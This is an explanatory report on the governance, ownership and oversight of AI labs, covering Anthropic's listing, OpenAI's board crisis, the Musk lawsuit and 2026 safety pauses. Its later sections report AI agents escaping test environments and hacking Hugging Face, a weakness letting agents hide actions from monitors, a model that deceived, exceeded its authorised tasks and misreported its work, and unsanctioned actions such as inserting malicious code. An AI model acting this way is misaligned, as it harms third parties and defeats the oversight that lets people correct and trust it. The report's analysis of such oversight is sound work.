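Investors in these companies get unusually little power in exchange for their money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pursuing the public benefit may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that the founders' and the Trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. These candid warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor who loses money over a delayed model will find it hard to claim that the risk wasn't disclosed.

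Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported record initial proceeds of $81.3 billion. Anthropic issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the initial sale, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), so nearly all the money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders. The strong demand suggests that investors either accept the mission's costs or don't expect them to be large.

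OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might not go ahead for a while. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. A public prospectus would have to explain the Foundation's control and the condition that directors ignore shareholders' returns when deciding on safety, but OpenAI's draft isn't public, so investors can't yet see how it will describe them.

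#### Cloud and chip suppliers

Some of the labs' suppliers are also owners. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies as buyers in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing. Google part-owns Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through DeepMind.

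Google's and Amazon's Class N shares in Anthropic normally carry no votes, but investors can also influence a company through contracts. Anthropic has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the agreements. The commitments include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the total payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, although its latest quarter's revenue, multiplied by four, would be nearly $68 billion.

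Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because it would still have bills to pay while rivals took its customers. The company's contracts may restrict its directors more than the wording of their legal duties does.

#### Employees with equity

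The labs pay employees partly in shares, so even the people who test models have a financial interest in fast growth. Suppose an evaluator owns 50,000 Anthropic shares. They were worth $4.15 million at the offering price and gained about $700,000 on the first day of trading. If her report delayed a launch and the price fell by 10%, she would lose several hundred thousand dollars. She might report the problem anyway, and a disaster could cost her much more, but the incentive still matters.

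Employees who can sell their shares may be more independent, because once they have sold, they can afford to object or leave. Citing an unnamed source, Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI was planning to let employees sell shares at the $852 billion valuation. Newly rich safety researchers might also retire, which would not help their team or its independence.

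Anthropic's Class E shares also give employees some formal power, but only on a few matters and only while the founders' Class F share exists. OpenAI employees who own shares can't vote on who governs the company, because the Foundation appoints the directors.

#### Customers and governments

Customers have contracts and can switch to another provider. As Popular AI notes, paying for Claude gives them no say over the rules it follows. Large customers can ask for stronger safeguards when they renew, but they can also ask for earlier access to a new model.

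Governments write the laws, buy the labs' products and, in OpenAI's case, supervise the charity that controls the company. These roles may conflict. In June 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI was discussing selling a stake to the US government, on terms that neither side had disclosed. If the government owned shares, it would gain from the growth of a company it might need to restrain.

#### The public

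Many people will own a small part of these labs through index-tracking funds, without deciding to. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that these funds, which buy shares in every large listed company, could take up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026. Savers in the funds share in the profits, but their votes can't outweigh the founders'.

The public may also benefit from the labs' charitable commitments. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its Public Benefit Fund, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The OpenAI Foundation also owns its stake for charitable purposes. But these commitments don't give the people whom a dangerous model might harm a vote on its release or the right to sue the directors who approved it.

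## Have these structures changed what the labs do?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has publicly used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned as chief executive within five days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training and testing for safety reasons, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. None of these decisions was reversed as Altman's dismissal was, but executives appear to have made them, so they are weaker evidence of what boards and trustees can do.

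### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders with no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, whom the four removed as chair. The four said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

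OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, because a majority of the nonprofit's board could remove the chief executive and no shareholders could overrule them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary.

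But the directors could not keep the company running without Altman. On the Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had promised them jobs. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people. The employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

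This left the remaining directors with poor options, even if they cared only about the mission. If they held out, most of the researchers would probably move to an ordinary listed corporation, where no nonprofit could restrain them. On the night of 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and joined a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

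#### Was the dispute about safety?

The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman complained about his honesty and did not accuse him of launching a dangerous product. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, and that this made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. *The Wall Street Journal* published an example in March 2025, in an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. Altman had reportedly told Mira Murati, his chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model did not need review by the company's joint safety board with Microsoft. When Murati asked the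 top lawyer, he did not confirm this.

These accounts are compatible. Directors who meet only occasionally depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, and if they stop believing him, they can't judge questions about safety or anything else. But the dispute was not a clear choice between safety and profit, as a vote to stop a launch would have been.

In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. He also said that in the days after Altman's dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

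This is one participant's sworn account, but it suggests that the directors had considered the dismissal for a long time and prepared for it badly. The merger talks are also some of the best evidence that the nonprofit structure affected the directors' thinking, because a board that answered to shareholders could hardly have justified talks about handing a company worth $86 billion to the managers of a smaller rival.

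#### Would an ordinary company have done the same?

Any board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but an ordinary one would probably have consulted its largest investor first, because that investor could help vote the directors out. OpenAI's structure made the dismissal easier by letting its directors skip this step. Skipping it also contributed to the dismissal's reversal, since the directors began the weekend without Microsoft's support or a chief executive whom the staff would accept.

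The OpenAI Foundation would face the same difficulty today if it tried to have Altman removed. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was about ten times the 2023 figure, so employees have more to lose from a crisis. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who now have written conditions to enforce, might give a future board some support that the old one lacked.

### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

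After OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, Musk asked a court to do it. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back after he had invested $38 million in its early years. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove both men and order the repayment of up to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations were unconditional and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure under his control.

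In May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on these arguments. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI relied on time limits of three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, five years before the suit. The verdict was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. According to Fortune (2026), she said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

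Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. He is right that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. An appeal would probably have to overturn the finding on timing before anyone could argue about the purpose, and the judge thought substantial evidence supported that finding. For now, the case shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a charity's mission, since even a founder who could afford any lawyer went through a trial without getting a ruling on his main question.

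### What the labs stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that their models had also escaped their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in some detail, while Anthropic announced its own halts more briefly in a post on 31 August.

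| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; resumed one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks; released on 3 September |
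| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days; resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations | Not clear |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of post-training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Running it on a model that can hack is risky, because the tasks may require software tools and the model may find that breaking a rule earns a reward.

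#### Who made the decisions?

Altman announced the August pause himself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI's longer explanations, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), use "we" throughout and mention no board or committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on safeguards, so Altman or a senior colleague most likely ordered the pauses.

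The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, may also have acted. According to Fortune (2025), its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever used this power, citing confidentiality. Confidentiality may help members speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee intervenes often or never. OpenAI could fix this without revealing any discussion by publishing how many launches the committee delayed each year.

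Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it isn't known whether Jain also made the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done, and that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off. So even after merging Jain's teams with research in July, the company held back a launch on safety grounds just before its developer conference, though it was still under close scrutiny after two escapes.

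OpenAI has also given more authority to the people on duty. Since August, its monitoring system has paged the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This resembles a reactor operator's authority to shut down without commercial approval, and nobody has to prove that the danger is real first. It is hard to tell from a company blog post whether staff would follow the rule during an expensive training run.

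There seems to be no public account of who ordered Anthropic's halts or of any part the Long-Term Benefit Trust played. The trustees have no authority over daily management, so they probably could not have ordered the halts directly.

#### What did the decisions cost?

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher estimate is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Anthropic, a close rival whose spending is public, paid about $49 million a day for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $15 million about every seven hours.

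Monitoring is the lasting expense, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used in the model activity being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

The delay was modest. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, which protected the public but also let the company start selling the model's other abilities. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably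 cost OpenAI more than this delay, since it had planned to build that model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

The delay brought OpenAI some improvement in model behaviour. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. But the September escape came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under stricter rules, so the first round of repairs was not enough. GPT-6.1's results also suggest that better behaviour in one model does not reliably carry over to its successor.

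### Why did they stop?

The simplest explanation is that the companies needed to secure their own computers. OpenAI's agents had breached its internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, and any company would disconnect software that did this. This explains the July and September pauses well, because OpenAI resumed the work once it believed it had closed the escape routes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents during the September pause to look for more escape routes, and closed the ones they found before restarting.

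Legal liability supports the same conclusion. Breaking into other people's systems can lead to lawsuits and prosecution, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November. OpenAI couldn't have known in August which suits would follow, but its lawyers must have expected some.

Reputation mattered with employees as well as customers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, employees pressed for caution in 2026 as effectively as they had pressed for Altman in 2023. They had influence because they were hard to replace, not because of the company's legal form.

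Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the August pause. OpenAI was acting before the White House accord existed, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in binding rules. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already required its directors to put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. Those agreements might have influenced executives who knew that a state could later ask how they had decided, but no public evidence shows that either attorney general demanded a pause.

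The mission explains some details better than the other motives do. OpenAI said it was collecting stronger evidence of a model's alignment before its largest training run, which it did not need to do to secure a test environment. It also published its doubts about Astra within a day and acted without waiting for its rivals, although Altman wanted the whole industry to agree on shared standards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the announcement one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman three years earlier, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

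Still, a company with no special mission might have done most of this. In June 2024 Microsoft, an ordinary listed company, postponed Recall, a flagship AI feature of its new computers, days before launch because security researchers had criticised it. Google held back its chatbots before ChatGPT appeared, partly because its leaders feared for the company's reputation. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could also have been good business, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a faulty product. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run is the hardest decision to explain commercially, because no customer would have seen the model for some time. But an internal model had just attacked another company, so even a purely commercial manager had a reason to wait.

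OpenAI has since cited the August pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The commitment has the same weakness as the older promises, because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. The stops came after visible failures and ended within weeks. A better test would be a long pause based only on an internal warning, or a public refusal by Kolter's committee to approve a launch Altman wanted.

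### Competition and share sales

A lab loses more by pausing when a rival keeps working. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) described how Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI over the previous year, with a leading programming tool and reported annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. OpenAI's spending on computing infrastructure was still rising, and each week without a new product gave customers another reason to choose Claude. This may help explain why OpenAI released Astra with its most dangerous functions restricted instead of waiting until it could offer everything safely.

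Investors can push a lab toward more caution or less. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, a month after the verdict in Musk's case had removed one obstacle. A company about to sell shares wants to show buyers growth and new products. It also wants to avoid an accident that would frighten them, since an attack by its AI agents a week before the sale could cost it more than a late model. OpenAI's decisions in August and September are consistent with both motives, and outsiders can't tell which one drove them without seeing what executives and bankers told each other.

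Anthropic's listing came 80 days after its August post, and buyers paid record sums despite the halts. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a company can admit to stopping work for safety without losing its investors. However, the halts were brief and the company was growing fast. Buyers might have reacted differently if Anthropic had stopped all frontier training for a year.

A listing also shows how much caution costs shareholders. Anthropic's market value exceeded $2 trillion on its first day, so a 5% fall would cost shareholders about $100 billion within hours. The founders keep the majority of votes and could ignore the fall, but their employees hold shares too. In 2023, a planned share sale gave OpenAI's staff a financial reason to want their chief executive back. Employees of a listed company can check every day how much a board decision they disagree with has cost them.

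### What can outsiders compel?

The labs have accepted several kinds of outside checks since the incidents, and new laws add others. These checks differ most in what happens when a company refuses them.

| Arrangement | What it can compel | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the lab has agreed to in a contract | Yes, with less access than Amodei proposed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it needs the lab's consent | Yes, since 2023 |
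| White House accord | Nothing legally | Signed on 29 September 2026; audits not known to have begun |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, compliance with it and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar publication, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Documents, access to models, and restriction or withdrawal from the EU market | Enforceable for these models since August 2026 |

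#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to carry out their September commitment on embedded evaluators. In a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, evaluators from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

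The same week, OpenAI reported that its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may have fixed the earlier weaknesses by then and "trivially" excludes difficult routes. But they show why independent findings matter, since OpenAI described the result in favourable, though accurate, terms, while outsiders explained what an agent might have done undetected.

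An evaluator can't order OpenAI to fix anything. Its influence comes from publishing its findings, and it may hesitate to publish harsh ones if it hopes the company will renew its contract. A law or an independent fund that guaranteed evaluators access and pay would reduce this problem.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill, as a case in September 2026 showed. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards to a limited number of vetted American organisations. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

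The reason is unclear and may be disputed. The report raised the concern that tighter American controls on frontier AI were beginning to limit Britain's access, and government officials pointed to Anthropic's decision to restrict the less protected version to a few American organisations. If American controls were the cause, the case is weak evidence about Anthropic's commitment to outside testing. Either way, the institute had no right to demand the model.

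Losing such access would matter because it lets an outsider find behaviour that the companies might have preferred to describe themselves. Axios reported that the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but these counts do not show which model was more dangerous unless the institute tested both equally often.

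#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so that part required little of them. It required more of Meta and xAI, where one man can replace the directors who would sit on the committee. The promise of an auditor could matter at all the labs, but its value depends on who chooses the auditor, what standard they apply and whether the public sees the result. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but no equally settled rules exist for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough.

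#### Laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire one, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak arrangement. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, since Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every 15 minutes. The law is more useful for getting evidence and holding companies to their published promises. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could have a larger effect, because the state is also asking for a court order, but the court has not yet decided.

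The European Union has more power. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $1 billion. The code of practice that accompanies the law comes close to an audit requirement. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions if a similar model is already known to be safe or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

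The Commission's power is clearest once a company offers a model in Europe, when it can order the company to withdraw the model. The summer's incidents happened before that point, during training and testing. It is much less certain that a European official could have stopped a training run in an American data centre, and at that stage the decision still rested with the companies' own managers.
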